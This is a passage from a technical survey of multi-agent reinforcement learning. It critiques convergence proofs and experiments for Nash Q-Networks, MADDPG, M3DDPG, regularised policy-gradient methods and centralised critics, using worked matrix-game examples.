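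In *Softened Approximate Policy Iteration for Markov Games* (2016), Pérolat, Piot and colleagues suspected a gap in the proof. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2025) confirmed it with a counterexample, a three-state game in which only the minimiser has a choice. In the first state, its two actions give the same immediate reward, but one leads to a state with reward 1/2 forever and the other to a state with reward −1/2 forever. If all estimates start at zero, the two actions look equally good. If the algorithm picks the wrong one, every step in the resulting direction increases the error measure, however short the step is, so the search for an acceptable step never ends.

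Several repairs have valid proofs. Winnicki and Srikant apply Shapley's update a few times before choosing the new policies, a technique called lookahead. In the one-state game, two updates take the estimate from 12 to 1.5, at which the stage game already has the right equilibrium. They prove that, with enough lookahead, the error falls exponentially in every discounted zero-sum game.

Badger and colleagues propose a different safeguard. Their algorithm evaluates both policies exactly, as naive policy iteration does, but then checks whether the largest difference between the new estimates and Shapley's update of them has fallen enough. If it hasn't, and a limited number of Shapley updates don't reduce it enough, the algorithm discards the new estimates and makes an ordinary Shapley update to the old ones.

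On the larger Markov games, with 200 to 1,000 states, the median run took 2.3 seconds, compared with 253 seconds for value iteration. Naive policy iteration also took 2.3 seconds, so it seldom had trouble with these games. But it got stuck in a cycle on a set of inventory problems in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities within limits.

In a third result, *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) proves convergence when one player moves only a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its equilibrium strategy and the other best-responds in every round, as in Hoffman and Karp's version. The argument above shows that each round multiplies the error by at most $1-\eta(1-\gamma)$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 0.999.

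None of these proofs covers the Nash Q-Network, because its target contains no lookahead or best response and it has no test for rejecting a bad evaluation. Badger and colleagues' test would be hard to add, because it needs the largest error over all states, which a program cannot measure from sampled play. Gradual changes do have some experimental support. Pérolat and colleagues found that softened versions of Newton's method were more stable and performed better than the originals on artificially constructed games. At most, this evidence suggests that the Nash Q-Network may avoid the cycle in practice.

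### The test in simulated network defence

Xie and colleagues tested the method on the CAGE Challenge 2 scenario in CybORG, a simulator for research on automated network defence. Red tries to break into computers on a network and spread, while Blue can analyse a computer, restore it, block traffic or set up decoys. Blue's reward is negative and reflects the severity and spread of the intrusion.

They trained both players for 1,000 epochs and then tested Blue against B-line, a scripted attacker with a fixed aggressive strategy. The test lasted 200 epochs of 64 episodes each, with 1,000 moves per episode. Blue's mean total reward levelled off at −5,662.69, or about −5.7 per move, with a standard deviation of 4,349.63. The best result, −3,665.44, came at epoch 128.

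If the standard deviation is across the 64 episodes of one epoch, the mean has a standard error of about 544. The average is reasonably precise, but rewards varied greatly between individual episodes. Xie and colleagues describe the test as an evaluation of trained agents, yet they report that rewards improved steadily during it. Frozen policies facing a fixed opponent would not improve from one epoch to the next, so it is unclear whether Blue was still learning.

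It is also unclear whether −5,662.69 is a good score. According to the paper's conclusion, the equilibrium-based policies consistently outperform a heuristic baseline, but the paper gives no score for that baseline, for ordinary single-agent training against B-line, or for an untrained Blue.

Even a strong score against B-line would be little evidence of robustness, because an attacker trained specifically against the frozen Blue could do at least as much damage, and possibly far more. Xie and colleagues did not train such an attacker, although robustness to "the range of possible advanced threats" is the main reason they give for using equilibria.

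The training curve is also inconclusive. Blue's mean reward rose by about 3.8 per epoch over the 1,000 epochs, but in a zero-sum game this could mean either that Blue improved or that Red got worse.

Another measurement suggests that the defence was weak. Episodes ended with an average of 107.1 successful "impacts", and the worst had 539. Xie and colleagues define an impact as an action of Red's, so the average would mean that the attacker succeeded on about one move in nine. The number rose almost linearly through the episode, so Blue got no better at stopping these attacks as an episode went on. Contrary to their own definition, Xie and colleagues attribute the impacts to Blue and take them as evidence of its growing offensive strength.

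Two technical choices further complicate the result. Training used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a reward 500 moves away less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one, whereas the test weights all 1,000 moves equally. The implementation also trains the critic with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors, instead of the squared error in the method's definition. If a joint action's target is −100 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, the squared error leads to an estimate of −10, the correct average, while the Huber loss with its common threshold of 1 leads to about −0.1. Unless the rewards are scaled down, rare but severe losses could therefore have almost no effect on the critic's matrices or their equilibria.

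### DNQ and the bidding game

In June 2026, the same group applied the idea to auctions in *DNQ* (Xie, Koh and colleagues, 2026), which trains two to four bidders who compete over five turns. Each bidder starts with a random budget. On every turn, all bidders bid at the same time and the highest bid wins, with ties broken at random. The winner receives a reward of 1 and pays its bid from its remaining budget. Each policy receives its own budget and the results of the previous turn as input, while the critic receives every bidder's budget.

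Training again cycles through collecting play, fitting a critic, solving for equilibria and copying them. The critic has two versions. The exact critic predicts every bidder's payoff for every combination of bids. The pairwise critic, which needs fewer outputs, predicts a separate zero-sum matrix for each pair of bidders, with a payoff of 1 if the first wins, −1 if the second wins and 0 if someone else does.

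| Setting | Exact critic | Pairwise critic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, budgets up to 10 | 242 | not tested |
| 3 bidders, budgets up to 10 | 3,993 | 363 |
| 4 bidders, budgets up to 15 | 262,144 | 1,536 |

With three or more bidders, the strategies that the policies copy are not guaranteed to form an equilibrium, even for a single turn. The pairwise version solves each pair's matrix and averages each bidder's strategies across its pairs. The exact version searches only for equilibria in which no bidder randomises. If it finds one, the policies copy it. If it finds several, they copy the average, and if it finds none, the program skips the state.

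Outside zero-sum games, an average of equilibria need not be an equilibrium. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose the first action, 1 if both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. If we average the two deterministic equilibria, each player chooses each action half the time. Either player would then do better by always choosing the first.

Both versions have a more basic limitation, even with two bidders. Xie and colleagues fit the critic only to immediate rewards. The target has no term for the next state, so the matrix shows who wins the current turn but not how the winning bid hurts that player later. The method therefore no longer solves the five-turn game, though training is easier because the targets don't depend on the changing policies and the cycle of naive policy iteration cannot arise.

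For example, suppose two bidders each start with a budget of 10. If only the current turn counts, the only equilibrium is for both to bid 10, since any lower bid loses to 10. An opponent who looks ahead can bid 0 on the first turn, let the other bidder spend everything, and then win the remaining four turns by bidding 1 each time. The bidder that copied the critic's equilibrium wins one turn in five, whereas an optimal policy would win half of them on average.

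The experiments measured critic loss, training time, the share of the budget spent, and the entropy of the policies, which is lower when a bidder randomises less. With two bidders, the critic's loss fell steadily and the policies became more concentrated. With three bidders, the exact critic took about three times as long as the pairwise critic to train for 300 epochs. The exact critic reached a lower loss, but bidders trained with the pairwise critic spent slightly more of their budgets and their policies had slightly lower entropy.

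The gap in training time was much wider with four bidders. The pairwise version trained for 200 epochs in about 40 minutes, and its loss fell from 0.65 to 0.10. The exact version took about 20 hours for 87 epochs, and its loss fell from 0.41 to 0.13. Each epoch of the exact version took nearly 70 times as long. These results come from a single representative run, whereas results for the other settings were averaged over three runs.

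The savings in computation are convincing, but the losses of the two critics are not comparable. With three bidders, always predicting a one-in-three chance of winning gives the exact critic a mean squared error of 0.22, while always predicting 0 gives the pairwise critic an error of 0.67 per pair. The exact critic's lower loss is therefore partly due to scale. With four bidders, always predicting a one-in-four chance gives the exact critic a loss of 0.19, and 20 hours of training reduced that by only about a third.

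Xie and colleagues treat high spending and low entropy as signs of effective bidding, but in this game one would also expect both from bidders that ignore the future. A bidder that always spends its whole budget on the first turn it can win has the lowest possible entropy, yet the opponent in the example beats it by four turns to one. The experiments do not match the trained bidders against other bidding strategies or test how exploitable they are.

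## Centralised critics trained by policy gradient

The Nash Q-Network relies on an equilibrium solver throughout training. Another family of centralised critics doesn't require solving matrix games. Each player improves its policy network by policy gradient, using the critic to determine which direction to shift the network's weights to raise the player's expected reward.

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG). It allows any number of agents, whose goals may agree or conflict. It was built for continuous actions, such as the force on a moving body, where a critic cannot list a value for every joint action.

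### One training step of MADDPG

With two players, each player $i$ has a policy $\mu_i(o_i)$ that outputs a single action for each observation, and a critic $Q_i(o_1,o_2,a,b)$ that takes both observations and both actions and outputs one number. Separate critics allow the players to have different rewards.

1. Each player acts on its own observation and adds random noise to explore. The program stores the observations, actions and rewards in a replay buffer.
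2. For a random batch, the program forms the target $y_i = r_i + \gamma\,\bar{Q}_i\big(o_1',o_2',\bar\mu_1(o_1'),\bar\mu_2(o_2')\big)$, where bars mark slowly changing copies of the networks.
3. Gradient descent moves $Q_i$ towards the target.
4. The program computes the slope of $Q_i$ with respect to player $i$'s own action, at the action that its current policy would choose. The opponent's action comes from the batch. The program then adjusts the policy's weights to move the action uphill.
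5. Each copied network moves 1% of the way towards the current one.

Suppose the maximiser's critic has learned $Q(a,b) = ab$, its policy chooses $a = 0.2$, and the opponent's action was $b = -0.5$. The slope of $Q$ with respect to $a$ is $-0.5$, so a gradient ascent step with step size 0.1 lowers the action to 0.15.

Lowe and colleagues give two reasons for showing the critic both actions. First, as with a joint-action table, the rewards and transitions that follow a given input no longer depend on the opponent's policy. Second, the gradient is less noisy. In the two-by-two game with rows $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, a player that ignores the column sees its first action earn sometimes 2 and sometimes −1. In a simple cooperative game where each of $N$ agents has two actions, a gradient estimated from one sample points the right way with probability only $0.5^N$, or about one in a thousand for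 ten agents.

However, averaging an exact joint-action critic over the opponent's current actions gives the same policy gradient as an exact critic of the player's own actions. The centralised critic removes noise, but any cycle in the underlying dynamics therefore remains.

MADDPG's policies are also deterministic, which is a limitation because some continuous games require randomising. Suppose the players choose numbers $a$ and $b$ between −1 and 1, and the maximiser receives $(a-b)^2$. A maximiser that picks −1 or 1 with equal probability guarantees an average of at least 1, which is the value of the game. Any single choice of $a$ guarantees only 0, because the minimiser can match it.

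### MADDPG's competitive experiments

Lowe and colleagues used a simple two-dimensional world in which agents move among landmarks. To compare MADDPG with DDPG, the single-agent algorithm it extends, they trained agents for both sides of each game with each method, then played the resulting agents against each other.

In the physical deception game, two agents know which of two landmarks is the target and try to reach it without revealing it to an adversary. In predator-prey, three predators chase faster prey. The last two columns of the table show how often the predators touched the prey per episode. In those columns, the "agents" are the predators and the "adversary" is the prey.

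| Agents | Adversary | Agents reach target | Adversary reaches target | Touches, prey 30% faster | Touches, prey twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 39.2% | 11.0 | 0.202 |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 16.4% | 16.1 | 0.405 |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 59.0% | 10.3 | 0.298 |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 38.6% | 9.4 | 0.321 |

MADDPG has a clear advantage in physical deception, whichever side it trains. In predator-prey, which predators look stronger depends on the prey. MADDPG predators caught DDPG prey far more often than DDPG predators did, but against the fastest MADDPG prey, DDPG predators averaged 0.298 touches and MADDPG predators 0.202. These averages come from only three training runs.

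In a third game, Alice sends Bob one of two messages, and Eve, who listens in, tries to reconstruct it. Alice and Bob, trained with MADDPG, communicated successfully 96.8% of the time, while Eve, trained with DDPG, succeeded 44.4% of the time, slightly less often than she would have by guessing. When Alice and Bob were trained with DDPG and Eve with MADDPG, Bob succeeded 65.3% of the time and Eve 64.3%.

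None of these tests measures exploitability, since every opponent came from ordinary training. Lowe and colleagues recognised that competing agents can overfit to each other and end up with brittle policies, so they trained several policies for each agent and picked one at random for each episode. In physical deception, against agents with a single policy, an adversary with such an ensemble spent 5.55 frames at the target, compared with 4.25 for an adversary with one policy. The advantage was smaller against agents that also had ensembles, at 4.44 frames compared with 4.10. An ensemble also allows some randomising. In the game with payoff $(a-b)^2$, an ensemble of two policies, one always playing −1 and the other always playing 1, would be optimal.

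According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), researchers no longer use MADDPG widely, but they have adopted its centralised critic extensively.

### M3DDPG and the worst-case opponent

Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, tried to make MADDPG's policies more robust. Their algorithm, M3DDPG, assumes that the other agents will act in the worst possible way. For the maximiser, the target becomes

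$$y = r + \gamma \min_{b'} \bar{Q}\big(o_1',o_2',\bar\mu_1(o_1'),b'\big).$$

If the critic used the exact minimum, it would estimate how the policy does against a best response, as the exploiter's critic does in Nash-DQN. Computing that minimum is intractable with continuous actions and a neural network, so M3DDPG starts from the action that the opponent's policy would choose and moves it a short distance $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers $\bar{Q}$ fastest. It changes the opponent's action in the same way when it updates the policy. This requires one additional gradient computation, and setting $\alpha = 0$ recovers MADDPG.

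A short step can miss the opponent's most damaging action. Suppose $\bar{Q}$ depends on the opponent's action $b$ as $-(b-0.1)^2$, where $b$ lies between −1 and 1, and the opponent currently plays 0.5. A step of 0.1 moves $b$ to 0.6 and lowers the estimate from −0.16 to −0.25. The worst case is −1.21, at $b = -1$, in the opposite direction. A larger $\alpha$ gives a longer step but makes training less stable. Li and colleagues chose $\alpha$ from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They acknowledge that their agents explore only locally worst cases and may still do badly against very different strategies.

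Li and colleagues tested M3DDPG on four of the earlier games, using 2,500 fixed starting configurations. In every game, the agents scored highest when they were trained with M3DDPG and their adversary with MADDPG, and lowest when the two methods were swapped. The researchers then froze the agents and used DDPG to train a new adversary whose reward was the negative of the agents' reward. M3DDPG agents kept a higher reward than MADDPG agents in all four games.

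The second test resembles Littman's test with challengers, so it is better evidence of robustness than the matches between the two methods, but it can still underestimate exploitability. The results also come from games with teams of two or three against one adversary, so they do not show that either method finds an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game.

### Why a perfect critic does not ensure convergence

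In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The maximiser wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let $x$ be the maximiser's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let $y$ be the same difference for the minimiser. The maximiser's expected payoff is then $xy$, and the only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

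Suppose both players know this payoff exactly. The slope is $y$ for the maximiser and $-x$ for the minimiser, so gradient steps of size 0.1 give

$$x \leftarrow x + 0.1\,y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - 0.1\,x.$$

If both players update simultaneously, the new squared distance from equilibrium is

$$(x+0.1y)^2 + (y-0.1x)^2 = 1.01\,(x^2+y^2).$$

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005. Players who start at a distance of 0.1 spiral outwards and reach a distance of 1 after about 460 steps. The limits on $x$ and $y$ then stop them from moving further out, and they circle with a duality gap of about 1 or more, out of a possible 2. A linear program would find the equilibrium at once from the same information.

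Smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it. Averaging the policies would help in matching pennies and other matrix games. But Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich point out in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the usual proof for averages fails in stochastic games, because the value is not linear in each player's policy.

A pull towards uniform play stops the spiral. With a pull of strength 0.1, the updates become

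$$x \leftarrow x + 0.1\,(y - 0.1x), \qquad y \leftarrow y - 0.1\,(x + 0.1y).$$

The distance is now multiplied by $\sqrt{0.99^2+0.1^2}$, or about 0.995, at every step, so it halves in about 140 steps.

Matching pennies is a favourable case because its equilibrium is uniform, so the pull towards uniform play vanishes there. In most games, the pull moves the players away from the equilibrium. In the game with rows $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, each player chooses its first action with probability 0.4 at equilibrium. With the same pull, the maximiser settles at 0.409 and the minimiser at 0.393, and the duality gap is 0.032.

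Weakening the pull reduces this error but slows convergence. In matching pennies, a pull of 0.01 is too weak to stop the spiral at a step size of 0.1. The step size must be below about 0.02, and even the best one shrinks the distance by only 0.005% per step.

### Unequal learning rates

In one proved remedy for zero-sum stochastic games, Daskalakis and colleagues have one player learn much more slowly than the other. The faster player then stays close to a best response, so the slower player in effect improves its result against a worst-case opponent.

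In matching pennies, suppose the maximiser takes steps of 0.001 and the minimiser takes steps of 0.1. The minimiser keeps swinging between always showing heads and always showing tails. Its $y$ changes sign before the maximiser's $x$ can move far in one direction, and $x$ then moves back, so $x$ stays within about 0.1 of zero. The maximiser's policy therefore has an exploitability of at most about 0.1, while the minimiser's reaches 1.

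Daskalakis and colleagues prove a similar result for stochastic games with finitely many states and actions. Each player sees the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and updates its policy from complete episodes, without a critic. The number of episodes is polynomial in the size of the game and in $1/\epsilon$. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The game has some chance of stopping after every joint action.
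- Both players sometimes act at random.
- The starting distribution gives enough weight to the states that a player can reach with a best response.

The guarantee covers only the slower player, and only on average over its policies. A policy drawn at random from its training has an expected exploitability of at most $\epsilon$, but the final policy might be worse. Obtaining a good policy for the other player requires training again with the speeds reversed. The players also have to agree in advance on who learns slowly.

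The required learning rates are extremely small, proportional to $\epsilon^{10.5}$ for the slower player and $\epsilon^6$ for the faster one. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 requires rates of about $3 \times 10^{-11}$ and $10^{-6}$. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents.

### Optimistic updates with a slow critic

An optimistic update lets both players learn at the same speed. Each player predicts that the opponent's policy will change by as much as it did last time, and responds to that prediction. In matching pennies, this gives

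$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,(2y_t - y_{t-1}), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.1\,(2x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

The distance from equilibrium eventually shrinks by about 0.5% per step, as it did with the pull of 0.1. The optimistic update does not shift the equilibrium, because the correction disappears when the players stop moving.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*, extended this method to games with many states. At each state, both players make optimistic updates against a payoff matrix built from a critic's estimates of later values. The critic then moves its estimate for that state a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the way towards the payoff of the players' current policies. As in decentralised Q-learning, the values must change more slowly than the policies, so $\alpha_t$ falls to zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it is about 0.02 after 1,000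 iterations.

Like the Nash Q-Network's critic, this one values the next state by averaging over current play, but it changes more and more slowly, which allows Wei and colleagues to prove that the last iterates of both players converge. With exact payoffs, the squared distance from the set of equilibria is at most proportional to $1/T$ after $T$ iterations.

The proof limits the step size to $10^{-4}\sqrt{(1-\gamma)^5/S}$ for a game with $S$ states. For a game the size of Littman's soccer, with 760 states and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is about $10^{-8}$. If one sets the payoff-dependent constant to 1 and ignores the other constants, the bound on the squared distance falls below 1 only after about $3 \times 10^{41}$ iterations. The theorem therefore proves convergence but gives no practical estimate of training time.

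When the players must estimate their payoffs from play, they hold their policies fixed for a batch of moves before each update and mix in some random actions. The proof then assumes, as Zhang's later result does, that play reaches every state from every other within a bounded expected time. The duality gap falls at the slow $t^{-1/8}$ rate given earlier.

### Entropy regularisation

An entropy bonus is the usual way to push players towards uniform play. Each player receives an extra reward of $\tau$ times the entropy of its policy, and this entropy is largest when the player chooses all its actions equally often. The resulting matrix game has exactly one equilibrium, in which every action has positive probability.

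The duality gap measures how far this equilibrium is from a true one. In a matrix game where the players have $A$ and $B$ actions, it is at most $\tau(\log A + \log B)$. The entropy of the player with $A$ actions lies between 0 and $\log A$, so that player can gain at most $\tau\log A$ in ordinary payoff by deviating, because a larger gain would outweigh any loss of entropy bonus. The same argument gives $\tau\log B$ for the other player. With 50 actions each, a $\tau$ of about 0.0013 guarantees a gap of about 0.01 or less.

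Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, combined the entropy bonus with extragradient updates. In each update, both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial point, and then use those gradients to step from their original point. In a matrix game, the last iterate approaches the regularised equilibrium at a geometric rate. For stochastic games, they used these updates as an inner loop in Shapley's value iteration, replacing the linear program at each state. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) merges the two loops, updating policies and values together but changing the values more slowly.

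With a fixed bonus, these methods converge only to a point near a Nash equilibrium. Wei and colleagues criticise an earlier regularised algorithm for this, since it stays a constant distance from equilibrium even with exact gradients. Getting closer requires a smaller $\tau$ and more iterations. *Near-Optimal Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov games* (2023) reports that the duality gap of the last iterate can fall at about $1/T$ in two-player zero-sum stochastic games. Such rates are measured in updates with exact payoffs, not moves of play, so they are not comparable with the sample bounds for tabular learners.

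All these guarantees depend on the zero-sum assumption, which MADDPG does not make. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, studied general-sum games with continuous states and actions, linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In these games, the players' exact gradients are all zero only at a Nash equilibrium. Yet in some of these games, players who follow these gradients from a random point near the equilibrium almost surely move away from it, however small their steps. In simulations, they ended up cycling.

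Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry (2024) prove in *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games* that, in general-sum games with finitely many states and actions, the players' policies approach a set defined by approximate equilibria. The approximation is close only if a single function closely tracks each player's gain from changing its policy.

### The 2025 re-evaluation

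The theory suggests that a policy gradient method with enough regularisation might not need an equilibrium solver. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on a large scale in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They suspected that ordinary policy gradient methods had done badly in earlier comparisons because researchers had tuned them poorly.

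They compared seven algorithms. Three were general policy gradient methods: PPO, a standard single-agent algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). MMD's update has three parts, which raise expected reward, pull the policy towards a fixed reference such as uniform play, and keep it close to the previous policy. PPO and PPG have similar parts, including an entropy bonus. The other four algorithms were:

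- NFSP and PSRO, which also appeared in the Nash-DQN experiments.
- ESCHER, which trains networks to minimise regret.
- R-NaD, a more specialised regularised method that its developers used for the board game Stratego.

The five test games were a version of liar's dice and four games on three-by-three boards, where the players cannot see each other's moves. A player can face millions of distinct situations in each game, but the games are small enough to compute best responses exactly. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that does this in about 30 to 90 seconds. The scores therefore do not depend on how well a trained exploiter learned, unlike those for M3DDPG and Nash-DQN.

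The experiments covered 50 settings for each algorithm and game, with three training runs per setting, or 5,250 runs in total. The five best settings for each algorithm and game were then trained again with ten new random seeds each, which added 1,750 runs. Retraining avoids crediting an algorithm for a lucky run during tuning. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

The three general policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and did about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO did well only occasionally, in a game where the first player has a deterministic winning strategy. In the four board games, at least half of PSRO's settings ended with an exploitability of about 0.99 or more, where 1 is the maximum. Direct matches between the algorithms gave a similar ranking.

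The strength of the entropy bonus had a large effect. Coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, whereas the defaults in seven popular software libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. A researcher who ran PPO with default settings would have had an entropy bonus too small to keep the policy close enough to uniform play, and might have concluded that policy gradient does not work in these games.

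The policies were still far from equilibrium. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their MMD implementation, they measured an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in one version of dark hex. Tabular solvers with access to the rules reduced exploitability to about 0.001 or less in the same games. Preliminary experiments suggested that all the learning algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps.

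Rudolph and colleagues say their results support their hypothesis but do not establish it. Four of the five games are similar, and the researchers tested only one version each of NFSP, PSRO and the regret-based approach, although dozens of variants exist. They also tuned the algorithms they expected to lose, which is why they published every run and setting.

In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024), Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar had already proved that one policy gradient method converges to a regularised equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Their guarantee applies to the best policy reached during training, which may not be the last one.

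The comparison weakens the case for algorithms that repeatedly train best responses and mix them. It provides less evidence about solving stage games, because none of the seven algorithms used a joint-action critic. In the Nash-DQN experiments, Ding and colleagues used an ordinary DQN as the self-play baseline and did not include PPO or another policy gradient method with a well-tuned entropy bonus. Their results therefore show that Nash-DQN improves on other DQN-based methods, but not whether the equilibrium solver is worth the extra computation when a policy gradient method needs much less.

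## When each player sees only part of the state

The Nash Q-Network's critic receives both players' observations, and the solver treats the critic's matrix as a game in which both players know everything the critic receives. Each policy then has to copy the solver's strategy using only its own player's observation. If one player knows something important that the other does not, the solver solves a different game from the one the policies play.

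### A game with one hidden draw

Suppose a game uses one of two matrices, each with probability 1/2. The maximiser, who chooses the row, sees which matrix is in use, but the minimiser does not.

| | First matrix, left | First matrix, right | Second matrix, left | Second matrix, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The solver works on one matrix at a time. The minimiser should always play right in the first matrix and left in the second. The maximiser then gets 0 in each, so both matrices have value 0.

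The minimiser cannot follow these strategies, because its observation is the same in both cases. If its policy plays left with probability $q$, the average cross-entropy is $-\tfrac12\log q - \tfrac12\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 1/2$. The policy therefore learns to play each column half the time.

A maximiser who sees the draw can reply with row 1 in the first matrix and row 2 in the second. Its average payoff is

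$$\tfrac12 \cdot 3q + \tfrac12\,(1-q) = \tfrac12 + q.$$

The copied policy therefore concedes 1.0, while always playing right concedes only 0.5. The maximiser's reply earns at least 0.5 whatever $q$ is, so 0.5 is the value of the game. More data or a larger network would not help the minimiser, because its policy already fits the targets as well as its observation allows.

The maximiser's targets are also useless here. The minimiser's full-information strategy gives both rows a payoff of 0, so all of the maximiser's strategies are optimal in each matrix. The solver may return row 2 for the first matrix and row 1 for the second, and a maximiser who copied these would get 0 against every opponent.

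### A wrong value and a wrong policy

Solving the matrices with full information gives a wrong value as well as a wrong policy. Minimax-Q and Nash-DQN would assign the position before the draw a value of 0, although its true value is 0.5. A maximiser who relied on that estimate would accept a sure 0.3 instead of playing, and so receive 0.2 less on average.

The Nash Q-Network avoids the wrong value because its target averages the critic's matrix over the policies the players use. If the minimiser chooses evenly and the maximiser replies as above, the average is 1.0, which is the expected payoff under these policies. But the minimiser still copies the solver's strategies, so it continues to concede 1.0. It would also accept a loss of 0.7 to avoid a position where it could limit its loss to 0.5.

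Averaging the two matrices and solving the result does not fix the problem. The average has rows $(1.5,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 0.5)$ and a value of 0.375, which would be correct if neither player saw the draw. In its solution, the minimiser plays left a quarter of the time, so a maximiser who sees the draw can get 0.75.

The correct matrix needs a row for each of the maximiser's plans, where a plan names a row for each possible draw.

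| Maximiser's plan | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 in both matrices | 1.5 | 0 |
| Row 1 in the first, row 2 in the second | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 in the first, row 1 in the second | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 in both matrices | 0 | 0.5 |

This matrix has a saddle point with value 0.5, where the maximiser matches its row to the draw and the minimiser plays right. But the number of plans grows exponentially. A card player with 52 possible private cards and three actions has $3^{52}$ plans for a single move, or about $6 \times 10^{24}$.

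A policy gradient method can find the minimiser's strategy without this matrix. Against the maximiser's best plan, the minimiser loses an average of 1.5 by playing left and 0.5 by playing right, so the gradient moves the policy towards right. The method averages payoffs over the hidden draw before changing the policy, whereas the Nash Q-Network finds a strategy for each draw and then averages the strategies.

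The bidding game that Xie and colleagues used for DNQ has the same problem. Suppose a bidder starts with a budget of 6 and its only opponent has a hidden budget between 1 and 10. DNQ's critic counts only the current turn, so bidding 6 is never worse than any other bid. But if the opponent is richer, no bid can win in equilibrium, and the target spreads evenly over all seven bids from 0 to 6. If the opponent has 3, the target spreads over 4, 5 and 6. The policy averages these targets over the opponent's possible budgets, so it bids 6 only 39% of the time on the first turn, even with a perfect critic. An opponent with a budget of 5 that bids it all would then win slightly more than half the time, although a bid of 6 would always beat it.

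### Bias and variance in centralised critics

Policy-gradient methods still require a choice about what information the critic receives. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) compares critics that receive one agent's history, meaning everything that agent has observed and done so far, with critics that receive every agent's history. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to critics that receive the true state.

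Both papers study cooperative games, in which all agents share one reward. Their comparison of gradients holds the other agents' policies fixed, so the same reasoning applies to a player whose opponent has the opposite reward. The comparison also assumes that each critic has learned its values exactly.

| Critic's input besides actions | Bias in the policy gradient | Variance of the policy gradient |
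|---|---|---|
| Own history | None | Lowest of the unbiased critics |
| All histories | None | At least as high as with own history |
| State | Possible | At least as high as with all histories, if unbiased |
| All histories and the state | None | Highest of the unbiased critics |

The two history critics agree on average for the same reason as the two kinds of critic compared for MADDPG, but here the average also covers what the other agents might have seen.

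The result on variance conflicts with the usual argument for centralised critics, which Lowe and colleagues also made for MADDPG. In the two-by-two game with rows $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, suppose the minimiser chooses each column half the time. Once trained, a critic of the maximiser's own actions always gives 0.5 for the first row, whereas a joint-action critic gives 2 or −1, depending on the column. The joint-action critic is easier to learn because it doesn't have to average over the minimiser's choices, but the policy updates then have to do that averaging, which makes them noisier.

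A program that knows both policies can remove part of this noise by averaging the critic's row over the opponent's action probabilities, but the part due to the opponent's hidden observations remains. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, two agents each see a random bit and guess the other's. They earn 10 if both are right, −10 if both are wrong, and 0 otherwise. An own-history critic always gives 0, while the joint critic's values have a variance of 50.

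A state critic can be biased because agents may reach the same state with different histories and then act differently. Lyu and colleagues show this with Dec-Tiger, a game in which two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Each time both agents listen, the team receives a reward of −2, and each agent hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Suppose both agents listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. The average reward for opening is −12.175, so the plan's expected return from the start is $-2 - 2 - 12.175 = -16.175$.

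The state critic values listening at −18.175. Its input includes the tiger's position but not how many times the agents have already listened. Two thirds of the agents' moves are listening moves, so the critic values each one as if there were a two-thirds chance that the agents would listen again next. Its estimate therefore reflects an average of three rounds of listening instead of two.

The error can be much larger. Once both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, opening the right door earns 19.93 on average, so listening once more before opening it is worth about 17.9. (Lyu and colleagues also give 19.93 for listening first, which omits the penalty for listening.) The state critic still gives −18.175. Training with this critic gives a policy little credit for gathering information, because the critic's input does not show whether the agents have gathered any.

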